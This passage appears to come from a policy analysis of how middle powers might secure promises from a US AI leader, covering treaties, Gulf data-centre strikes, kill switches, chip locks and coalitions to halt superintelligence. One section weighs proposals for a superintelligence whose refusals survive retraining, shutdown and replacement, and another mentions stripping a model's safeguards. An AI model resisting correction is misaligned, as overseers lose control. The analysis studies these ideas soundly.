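| South Korea | Treaty, 1953 | Act to meet the common danger | Yes, in territory South Korea administers |
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | Take lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary | Probably, as critical infrastructure |
| Bahrain | Agreement, 2023 | Meet at once to decide on a response | Only by way of talks |
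| United Arab Emirates | "Major defence partner" status, 2024 | No public promise to fight | No |
| Taiwan | Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | President and Congress decide what to do | No commitment |

None of these texts mentions data centres, but the three treaties cover them as part of a country's territory. A missile that hit a data centre near Amsterdam would therefore count as an armed attack on the Netherlands, whoever owned the building. Qatar's order is worded more broadly, covering any armed attack on the country's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure". But the next president could revoke the order with a signature, whereas withdrawing from any of the three treaties requires a year's notice. Since 2023, American law has also barred a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate.

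The NATO treaty also protects the United States. If Russia bombed a data centre in Virginia, the European allies would have to treat this as an attack on themselves. A European government that sabotaged American AI would therefore be attacking a country it had promised to defend. NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause only once, for the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

These treaties cover hacking less clearly. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its defence clause, and the United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that one could trigger theirs, but governments would decide at the time whether an attack qualified. Albania considered invoking the NATO clause after Iranian hackers disabled government services in 2022, but decided against it. A covert attack that spoiled a training run would probably fall below the threshold too.

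No treaty in the table treats cutting off access to AI as an attack, but the NATO and Japanese treaties commit the parties to seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies. An ally could have cited that commitment to Washington in June 2026, though neither treaty sets a penalty for breaking it.

Taiwan has the weakest protection relative to its importance in chipmaking. It had a defence treaty with the United States from 1954, but Washington decided that good relations with China mattered more. When it recognised the government in Beijing, it gave the year's notice that the treaty required, and the treaty ended in 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act calls an attack or an embargo a matter of "grave concern" and provides for arms sales, but leaves open whether the United States would fight.

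The Washington think tank Defense Priorities calls such countries "quasi-allies" and warns that they may wrongly believe they have American protection, and so neglect their own defences or provoke their enemies. But ambiguity may also restrain both Taipei and Beijing, because neither can be sure what the United States would do. It also gives Washington the bargaining power that Snyder associates with weak commitments, which may help explain why Taiwan agreed to move so much chip production to Arizona.

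### Gulf trust after the strikes

The Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March 2026 were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two of the countries with weaker promises. Stronger promises might not have prevented the attacks. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine critical of military intervention, points out that Iran attacked every member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including those that had tried to prevent the war by mediating. Iran attacked Qatar despite the executive order on its security.

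A security guarantee deters attackers by threatening them with American force, but Iran was already under American attack. American weapons still helped to limit the damage. According to *Why the Gulf Monarchies Will Not Turn Away from the United States* (Roll, 2026), American Patriot and THAAD air-defence systems were indispensable against Iranian attacks.

For the Gulf states this was entrapment as much as abandonment. Hellyer (2026) notes in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* that President Trump went to war despite their opposition. Hosting American AI may have added to the danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made investment in data centres a "loyalty test" and then also used the centres for its military. The claim about military use matters for any future host, because such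 use makes a data centre a more obvious target than civilian work like banking does.

The Gulf states' trust in American protection fell sharply. RUSI's *The Gulf's Zeitenwende Moment* called America's conduct a betrayal of its security guarantees. In mid-June, after more than three months of war, *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) cited Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts who said that confidence in American protection was deeply shaken. Even Raufoglu's *Iran Has Tested the Gulf. Now Washington Must Rethink Its Security Role*, an interview with the former Trump official Allison Minor, treats the attacks as proof that the traditional guarantee has limits. Minor wants the Gulf states to share more of their defences with each other.

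The Gulf states' behaviour has changed much less. On 7 August Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement, the Mecca Pact, with Türkiye and nuclear-armed Pakistan. But Roll observes that neither partner gave meaningful military help during the war, while China stayed neutral and Russia kept its close ties with Iran. Gulf sovereign wealth funds have an estimated $2 trillion invested in the United States, and nearly half of the money they committed in the first half of 2026 went to American deals. Some of those deals probably date from before the war, so this figure may understate the change. Roll also thinks partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia could give Gulf interests more influence in Washington.

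Guzansky and Tira (2026), in *The War with Iran from the Perspective of the Gulf States*, expect the Gulf states to keep hedging because they have no ideal alternative. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, wants them to diversify their partnerships while keeping the American one. They are staying with the United States mainly because no other country can replace it, which is a less reassuring reason for restraint than trust. That reason would weaken if China became willing to defend them and able to supply comparable weapons and AI.

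For now, the lack of an alternative also limits what middle powers can demand. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Saudi Arabia, despite its anger, to ask for firmer guarantees in return for hosting American bases. Saudi Arabia could threaten to move closer to China, but it has made that threat before, and the threat will lose credibility if the country never acts on it.

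## How the leader could make its promises believable

The treaties that protect Japan and the Netherlands from other countries do not protect them from the United States. They also need a reason to believe that it will not use its AI advantage to coerce or conquer them. Patell and Guest study how the United States could give such a reason to its adversaries, which might start a war out of fear that a dominant America would end their independence. Allies are less suspicious, but they too would have to trust future American governments.

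### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

A promise is believable if the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The power shift problem is that AI could make that loss trivial. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion with a neutral country and agreed to forfeit the money if it ever attacked a partner. The deposit would equal about 3% of today's American economy, but only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. A government intent on conquest could then decide that the gains were worth losing the deposit.

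A penalty larger than the gain from breaking a promise would also deal with the risk that the country's leaders or their aims change (the "type shift" problem), since it would deter even an aggressive government. Evidence of good intentions helps much less, because it concerns only the people now in charge.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that imposes a loss on the state taking it. The loss reveals something about the state or changes what it would gain later. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the loss occurs and whether it depends on how the state later behaves.

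| | Same cost whatever the leader does | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays at the start | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Leader pays later | Instalment cost | Tying hands |

To compare them, suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war now. An aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its partner later, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The partner cannot tell which kind of government it faces, and will attack unless it sees a convincing signal.

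A leader can tie its hands by making a later betrayal more damaging to itself, such as by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. Its loss of reputation would have to be at least 50 to hold back the aggressive government, and a loss that large is hard to create. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if the country gains from it, and other governments can punish the United States only while it still needs them. A president would probably lose more votes by betraying Britain than by betraying China, so a public promise may work better for allies. It also works better for a country with a record of restraint, and the threat to take Greenland damaged the United States' record.

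Sunk costs can't be recovered, whatever happens next. The United States could, for example, spend heavily on research into making AI follow rules, but companies want obedient AI anyway, so the spending would reveal little about the government's intentions. The more basic flaw is that an aggressive government would be willing to spend more than a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would spend up to 60 because it would also collect the prize. Any amount too high for the aggressive government would therefore be too high for the restrained one as well.

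Instalment costs fall due later but are just as unavoidable, like the upkeep of a military base in a country that the leader has promised to defend. They have the same flaw, because an aggressive government would pay the upkeep while it waited for its chance.

A reducible cost is one that the leader pays at the start and can recover through its later conduct. The standard example is bomb shelters, which cost money now but save lives in a war, so a state that builds them shows it is ready to fight. To show self-restraint, the leader would instead need something like a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its word. In the numerical example, a deposit of 50 is enough. Either kind of government would then pay it and keep its word, so the partner would learn nothing about the leader's character but would not need to. A deposit that large would be hard to find, and no state has tried anything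 similar on this scale.

### Rules inside the American government

Patell and Guest also suggest easier measures, though none would be enough alone. A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, by which they mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. This definition could miss an attack by AI-run weapons, which might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president inform only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

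These reforms might alarm the countries they are meant to reassure. If Washington suddenly restricted first strikes with AI-designed weapons, foreign governments could conclude that it was about to acquire such weapons. Regular diplomacy carries less of that risk. Verbal assurances are easy to give and so prove little, but frequent meetings would at least give partners fresh evidence of Washington's intentions after each change of government.

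### Taking the option away

The leader could make betrayal impossible or very difficult, instead of making it harmful to itself. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version is the active shield, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. It is a weapon with a built-in limit on its offensive use, such as an interceptor that can launch only after its sensors detect an attack. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but those locks stop only unauthorised people from firing them, so the government still can.

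Active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could use its other weapons for conquest. They would also have to resist deception, since their owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit on location is much simpler, because a missile that disables itself over Dutch territory only has to track its position. But the same missile could not help defend the Netherlands, an American ally, against an invader.

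Under automatic degradation, a leader that struck first would lose something valuable, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent. Under the deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions but refused to recognise them, and even an automatic penalty needs governments to carry it out.

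A third party could also hold American assets in escrow. If it had to return them on a fixed date, an aggressive leader would wait until then to attack. To avoid this, Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the asset. The United States could keep the chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The host would have to act before American forces took the chips back.

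American chips in the Gulf may accidentally give the UAE some leverage over the United States. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, reports suggested that the Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year planned for the UAE, and that American companies operating there would get the rest. That would put up to 400,000 American-run chips a year where the Emirati police could seize them. But the United States has most of its computing power at home and could probably manage without the chips in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also relies on American air defences, so it would be reluctant to seize the chips.

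Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today, and are not sure that it should.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The available measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but real governments are much less certain. A government might put the chance of each of Patell and Guest's three conditions for betrayal at 50%, and so the overall chance at 12.5%. If it refrains from attacking only when the overall chance is 10% or less, the United States just has to lower the government's estimate for the last condition, that the United States would use a decisive advantage against other states, from 50% to 40%. A few modest measures might do that.

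The leader could also try to change its rivals' other estimates. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI, and a rival that believed the United States had done so would have less reason to expect American dominance. Promises may not have to last forever, since a country that expects to catch up within ten years needs protection only for that long.

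Some of this doubt will disappear if AI keeps improving. Once the rival is sure that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will have it, the last estimate has to fall from 50% to 10%, which is far harder. Reassurance is therefore easiest while superintelligence still seems remote, which is also when governments see the least need for it.

### Hostages in business

Companies also make deals that courts cannot reliably enforce. Williamson (1983) argued in *Credible Commitments* that they sometimes support these deals with the economic equivalent of hostages, and he set out the reasoning at length in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

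A buyer orders a product to resell. The resale price could be anything from 0 to 100. The supplier has to spend 8 on special equipment before anyone knows the resale price, and another 40 to make the product if the buyer still wants it. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge 60 to cover its risk. The buyer then takes the product only if it can resell it for more than 60, which happens 40% of the time.

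Now suppose the buyer agrees to hand over 8 if it cancels. The supplier can then charge 48 and break even whether or not the buyer cancels. Because cancelling is no longer free, the buyer takes the product whenever the resale price is above 40. Giving this hostage raises the buyer's average profit from 8 to 10.

Partners will be more willing to build chip plants to supply the United States or reorganise their hospitals around its models, and will ask for less in return, if the United States would lose something by abandoning the arrangement.

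The choice of hostage matters too. Parisi (2017) defines a hostage as something valuable to the giver but of little or no value to the holder, unlike collateral, which both usually value equally. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, the chips in Abu Dhabi are a poor hostage, since the host could use them. But Raub (2009) points out in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* that a hostage the holder can use has an advantage, because it compensates the victim of a betrayal.

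In Raub's simplest model, the hostage only has to be worth more to the giver than the gain from cheating. When the giver might also lose the hostage by accident, there is an upper limit on its value too, because nobody would risk something worth far more than the deal.

The holder can also misjudge how much the giver values a hostage, as in a medieval case that Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* discusses. In 1152 the English baron John Marshal gave King Stephen his young son William as a hostage during a siege, then broke the agreement. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen let William live. Data centres would likewise be weak hostages if the leader could quickly rebuild them, or if the ally holding them could not bring itself to destroy them.

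### Kill switches on American data centres

Under Davidson's proposal, middle powers would hold kill switches for American data centres. They would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. If the United States withdrew that access once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips, they could disable or destroy the data centres. The threat resembles MAIM, except that the United States would agree to it in advance. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project.

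The United States can already cut off foreign access to American AI models. When Anthropic's models became unavailable abroad in June 2026, some people called the decision a "kill switch", according to Taylor's *What happens if America shuts off your AI*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has kept the power to withdraw access again. Giving allies a switch too would make the threat mutual, and Raub considers an exchange of hostages the obvious protection when both sides could cheat.

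False alarms are the most serious difficulty with a switch that destroys data centres. In June, allies lost access to two models for 18 days because of an American security concern. Everyone knows that destroying data centres in response would have been absurd, so such a switch could not have deterred the order to cut access. A switch that paused the machines until access was restored would be a more believable threat, and a mistake would do less damage.

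Even so, the risk of error limits how many countries can hold a switch. Suppose the deal is worth 1 a year to the United States, and the switch must be able to inflict a loss of 50 to outweigh the gains from dominance. A 1% yearly chance of a mistake gives the United States an expected loss of 0.5 a year, which it might accept. If ten allies each hold a switch with that error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is nearly 10% a year, and the expected loss is almost 5. The allies could require eight of the ten to act together, which would make mistakes much rarer. But the United States could then block the switch by keeping any three allies on its side.

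The codes could also be stolen. China would gain a great deal from stealing them, and every ally that held them would be another target for Chinese hackers. Dividing each code among several allies would help. Patell and Guest remark that China may already have an unofficial kill switch, because its Volt Typhoon hackers have broken into American infrastructure. The United States might also steal the codes or disarm the switch. It would probably be most able to do so once it had superintelligence, which is when its allies would need the switch.

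An ally could also use the switch for blackmail. A hostage that is useless to its holder is less tempting to steal, but the holder can still demand a ransom. A government that gained nothing by destroying a data centre could still threaten to do it unless Washington cut tariffs on cars. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit such commitments to reasonable demands, like respect for sovereignty. Joint control would also help, since eight allies are unlikely to risk American protection for one country's car exports.

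Finally, the United States could move its work to machines without a switch. If its computing power doubled every year and no new data centre had a switch, the switches would cover half of it after one year and an eighth after three. Allies would therefore need inspectors at every new site. They would also have to stop American engineers from removing the switches already installed, which is hard to do from abroad.

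### Locks inside the chips

Building the switch into the chip would solve part of this problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing it in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or refuse to run work that broke an agreed rule. In one version, each group of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by withdrawing an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to use this veto rarely, and see it mainly as a way for those that have fallen behind to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

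Rival governments would have to trust the device. Each side could build its own version of the second processor, and the chip could lock itself if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also test a random sample. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand fakes. But copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

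Companies already sell some of the parts, including security processors and tamper-resistant hardware, and open projects such as OpenTitan publish designs that anyone can check. But commercial products mostly have to withstand criminals and competitors, not a superpower that has the chip in its own laboratory. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full technology may take several years to develop, and the chips already in data centres lack it.

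As Aarne and Petrie note, no single state has a complete supply chain for the best chips, so three middle powers, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, could together refuse to supply their part unless the chips include the device. The United States could still stockpile chips without the device, but this would take time and its partners might notice.

Middle powers might disagree with Washington about what the device should enforce. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader grow as fast as it liked, as long as it did not threaten other countries' independence. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop it from getting too far ahead, for instance by capping its computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer the first, and countries that are behind may prefer the second. If those countries settle for a sovereignty guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appears ten years later, they may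 be too weak by then to insist on a new rule.

### A superintelligence that refuses

Davidson's plan for middle powers has a second stage in case they cannot keep up economically and militarily. If the United States is heading for total dominance, they should demand a superintelligence that, at a minimum, would never help to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. A more generous version would also guarantee them continued access to frontier AI and other new technology. Such a superintelligence would be the most ambitious kind of foreclosure guarantee, because an American government whose army depended on AI could not conquer anyone without its help.

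Davidson acknowledges that a binding refusal would have to survive retraining, shutdown, replacement by a more powerful AI, new laws, and an order to the American military to destroy the data centres. An AI that could withstand all of that would hold political and military power permanently. To check the guarantee, outsiders would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI, which Davidson likens to predicting who would win a civil war. Inspecting how the company had trained it would not be enough.

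Patell and Guest point out two more problems. First, AI systems already help build their successors, so each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the rule. But developers need to be able to change an AI's goals in case they got them wrong, and a rule that nobody can remove would prevent this. The same technique could also lock in a bad rule. Second, many inventions have both civilian and military uses. An AI that would never plan an invasion might design a better rocket engine, which the army could then use without the AI's help.

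Davidson also suggests a temporary version, in which superintelligence would refuse, for the next two years, to help crush middle powers. This could cover a period when AI improves very quickly through better software alone. After that, further progress would depend more on chips and machines, so the countries that supply them would regain some leverage, though little if the AI had spent those two years learning to replace ASML. An aggressive government could also wait for the deadline, as it could with a dated escrow. Still, a two-year promise is a much smaller thing to ask of Americans than a permanent one, and it would be useful if both sides spent the time negotiating what came next.

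Davidson thinks the most likely path is gradual. The United States would hand more and more control to AI that refuses to crush other countries, and there would be no clear point at which people lost the ability to take that control back. Americans might therefore give up that ability without ever deciding to, and their partners would not know when they had become safe.

### What middle powers could ask for now

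Middle powers could begin with the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. OpenAI's model specification and Anthropic's constitution are both public. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 already requires Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A line about respecting other countries' sovereignty would be a small addition, and the United States has already accepted that principle in the UN Charter.

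Such a line would not bind the US government, because training does not reliably make a model follow its specification. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and anyone who has a model's files can remove its refusals with a little more training. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. A government could order a model without ethical limits and keep it secret.

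For this reason, Davidson wants middle powers to demand to see the specifications of the powerful AI the US government uses, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Patell and Guest suggest that the government restrict access to any model without the sovereignty rule, and make any changes to the specification through a public process. If a later president deleted the rule, other countries would at least find out. This warning would be most useful while the United States still needed their chips.

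## When cooperation breaks down

A middle power that discovered such a change, or lost access to American AI for months, could realign with a rival leader, which today means China. It could also join other middle powers in resisting the United States, by depending on it less or by trying to slow its AI, or it could attack. Leicht expects countries that AI leaves behind to consider all three, but mentions sabotage of data centres only as something desperation might drive "already-combative nations" to do.

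Realignment and joint resistance are more likely than attack, partly because a government can try them in small steps and reverse them. A country that buys Chinese chips this year can return to Nvidia next year if the US government allows it.

### China as an outside option

China's best offer is its open-weight models, which Beijing cannot switch off once a country has downloaded them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap is wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, ranks the Chinese model GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Such a delay would hardly affect a tax office's work, but it might affect an army cyber unit's. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams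 (2026), of the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be about to grow. Chinese companies have relied on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented abroad, and on training their models on the outputs of American ones. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three practices in November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind.

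China has much less to offer in chips. Huawei makes about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls make it unlikely to catch up. If Europe, Japan and South Korea together buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, replacing those chips would take two and a half times Huawei's entire AI chip output. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, but its chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia to remain far behind the largest American one until at least 2028.

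China is also short of computing power at home. By the end of 2027 it will be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips from foreign clouds, up from 1 million this year, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If Washington does end those rentals, Chinese companies will want Huawei's chips for themselves.

Huawei is nevertheless trying to sell abroad. Malaysia has been considering its Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million government AI project, despite a US warning about them (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). If it picks them, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). As of 8 September,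 Malaysia had not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*).

An alternative supplier can improve the terms a country is offered, even if the country never buys from it. Egypt may already have benefited in this way. Huawei wants to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and Сизов reports that this prompted the Trump administration to work on a competing bid.

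### What switching would cost an American ally

Malaysia and Egypt have no defence treaty with the United States, but an ally that switched to China would risk losing American protection as well as its supply of chips. China would also be a strange replacement for some allies. Japan and Taiwan want American protection mainly against China, and most European governments fear Russia, which China has helped to keep trading despite Western sanctions.

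In the earlier model, cooperation with the United States is worth 1 a year, and protection makes up 0.4 of that. Suppose China offers an ally 0.4 a year in trade and AI but no protection, with a 5% yearly chance that China betrays the ally. Switching is then worth about 4 in total. The ally would stay with the United States unless it thought the yearly chance of American betrayal was above about 20%.

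Even past that point, it would have little reason to attack. If an attack has a 60% chance of success and success is worth 8, attacking is worth only 1.8, less than half as much as switching. If success is worth 15, attacking is worth 6 and becomes the better choice, but few allies could gain that much from a delay that might put China in the lead.

Realignment removes one obstacle to an attack, since a country that has left the American camp has no American trade or protection to lose. It would still face American retaliation, and Beijing might not want a new partner to drag it into a war with the United States.

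Most countries would rather not choose between the United States and China. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that balancing between the two could work well if both treat AI as something to sell. Balancing becomes much harder if the United States restricts access to its best models while China gives away slightly worse ones. A country that chose the cheaper Chinese option could regret it if the American models later turned out to be essential for its economy or defence.

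Washington may try to make countries choose between its own AI group and others. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the American AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the draft said that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover a group that middle powers set up themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Such a rule might keep Japan loyal without requiring it to give anything up, since Japan was not going to join the Chinese group anyway, but a country like Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, might leave the American one.

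### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that switched to China would still be allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins the race to superintelligence, a strategy that Alex Amadori and co-authors call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a hugely destructive war with its rival. The patron would then also have to respect its ally's sovereignty, although the ally could do nothing if it didn't.

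Suppose a government thinks its patron has a 60% chance of being first, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding the war and a 70% chance of behaving well afterwards. The chance of all four is about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the combined chance can be worryingly low even when each estimate is fairly optimistic.

Allying with a leading power may still be the right choice despite the low chance of success, because the alternatives may be worse. A neutral country would suffer from a runaway superintelligence or a world war just as much as an ally would. If neither happens, the ally in this example does well 42% of the time. A neutral country would depend on the goodwill of whichever power won, and might do no better. Amadori and co-authors therefore want middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rather than stay neutral.

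Amadori and co-authors also assume that whoever has the best AI will improve it fastest, so that the leader's advantage can only grow. A RAND model of competing blocs tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc uses it, and how much hardware and capital it has accumulated. In that model, the gap grows irreversibly under some conditions, but under others the blocs move back towards balance. If the blocs did rebalance, a patron would still need its allies, and the wager would be much more like an ordinary alliance. Amadori and co-authors accept that outcomes are harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development.

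### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and co-authors propose a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous AI research, members would move together from tighter export controls to sanctions, then to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

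The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. The European Union and Japan together would just about meet the output threshold, but they have only about 7% of the world's people. Adding Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia raises that share to roughly 9%. The population threshold would be very hard to reach without India, a Pax Silica member.

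Members would also need a way to check what others were doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that includes methods for detecting secret violations. It would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, and eventually restrict some AI research. By the paper's own account, the detection methods would not prevent open violations. A superpower could announce that it was going ahead, so deterring it would depend on the penalties.

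The penalties would depend on members staying in. Suppose stopping superintelligence is worth 30 to each of ten members, and membership costs each of them 1 in lost trade. If an ordinary member raises the chance of success by five percentage points, its membership is worth 1.5 to it, so it stays. If Washington then offers it extra chips worth 1 to leave, staying costs it 2, which is more than the 1.5 it gains. It therefore leaves, although the ten countries lose 15 in total as a result. The Netherlands would be harder to persuade to leave, because an embargo without ASML would achieve much less, but Washington would also offer the Dutch far more or threaten them with far worse.

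The proposal has two partial answers. Nobody has to give up trade until the coalition is large enough to matter, which protects the first countries to sign. And as the coalition grows, countries outside it lose more trade, until one superpower might join in order to isolate the other. That could work late in the process, but the coalition has to survive the early years first. Amadori and co-authors admit that complete isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. By then it might have built its own supply chain, which they expect to take only a few years.

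This kind of resistance could turn into an attack if the coalition invoked the right of self-defence. Its members would share the retaliation, which weakens the free-riding that otherwise discourages attacks. But the coalition would try economic measures first, and these might work or break it up. A government that found an embargo too expensive is unlikely to vote for a war. The UN Charter also allows self-defence only against an armed attack, and few lawyers would consider a training run an armed attack.

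### Buying together

Brookings proposes a far milder form of joint resistance. Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit a fixed share of their public purchasing to one another's AI and robotics companies, in areas such as power grids, telecommunications and defence. They would also share computing power and basic models, with each country's access proportional to its contribution. The aim is to have alternatives if the United States or China cuts them off.

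The money is already in public budgets. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, and 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

A member would be tempted to sell to its partners while buying cheaper Chinese equipment. This cheating would be fairly easy to spot because governments publish most of their large contracts, and the other members could respond by closing their tenders to the cheater and cutting off its access to the shared computing power. The arrangement therefore has a better chance of holding than an export ban, where smuggling is hard to detect and one supplier that stays out can ruin the ban. Members could also keep working with American and Chinese firms, so they would give up less by joining.

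Pressure from Washington is the bigger threat. Brookings expects Washington to consider attaching conditions to chip licences, imposing tariffs on semiconductors and reminding middle powers who provides their military protection. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so a single American licence decision could stop it. Europe's record on joint projects is mixed. Airbus succeeded with a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers that had placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had neither and produced no competitor to the American companies.

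If shared purchasing worked, it would make an attack less likely, because a country with a usable substitute loses less when the leader cuts it off.

### Fear that the leader loses control

Everything middle powers could get from the leader in return for cooperation, from chips to security guarantees, depends on the leader's intentions. But no trade deal removes the fear that even a leader with good intentions could build a superintelligence that escapes its control and harms its allies along with everyone else.

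Fear of a fatal accident can also outweigh the value of trade. In the model, cooperation with a completely reliable leader is worth 20, and an attacker gives that up and loses a further 3. If a country values its own survival at 1,000 on the same scale, an attack that reduced the chance of a fatal accident by 2.3 percentage points would make up for the total loss of 23. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a government that expected such an accident anyway.

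An attack would reduce the chance of an accident only if it slowed every country that might build superintelligence. A raid on American data centres alone would leave Chinese laboratories working, and the Americans might take fewer precautions afterwards to make up for lost time. A middle power that feared an accident should therefore want the United States and China to stop together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence, so stopping together may be compatible with keeping that lead.

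*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a joint halt can hold, despite critics' objection that each superpower would cheat. An invented example illustrates how fear can change whether a country would cheat. The winner of the race gains 100, and two racers are equally likely to win. If control of AI is lost, each country loses 500. If both stop, each gains 20 from safer technology. When fear is low, both think the chance of losing control is 10% if they race each other and 5% if only one continues. When fear is high, the chances are 40% and 20%.

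| | Low fear | High fear |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0 each | −150 each |
| One races alone | 75 for the racer, −25 for the other | 0 for the racer, −100 for the other |
| Both stop | 20 each | 20 each |

Whatever the other does, each superpower does better by racing when fear is low and by stopping when fear is high. Even when fear is low, both would prefer stopping together to racing each other. Middle powers can influence how afraid the superpowers are. A convincing warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, might do more to prevent an accident than any threat.

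The same warning might also frighten a government that has no influence over either superpower. Evidence about safety, such as the right to inspect a dangerous project or demand a pause, would reassure it.

### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

No partner has yet attacked a leading power's AI. The closest comparison is attacks on nuclear programmes, which were also meant to stop another state from acquiring a decisive technology. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The table lists the best-known of these cases and two later ones.

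| Attack | Relations before it | Trade at the time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | At war | None | The 1943 bombing cost a few months' production |
| Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | At war | Almost none | Minor damage |
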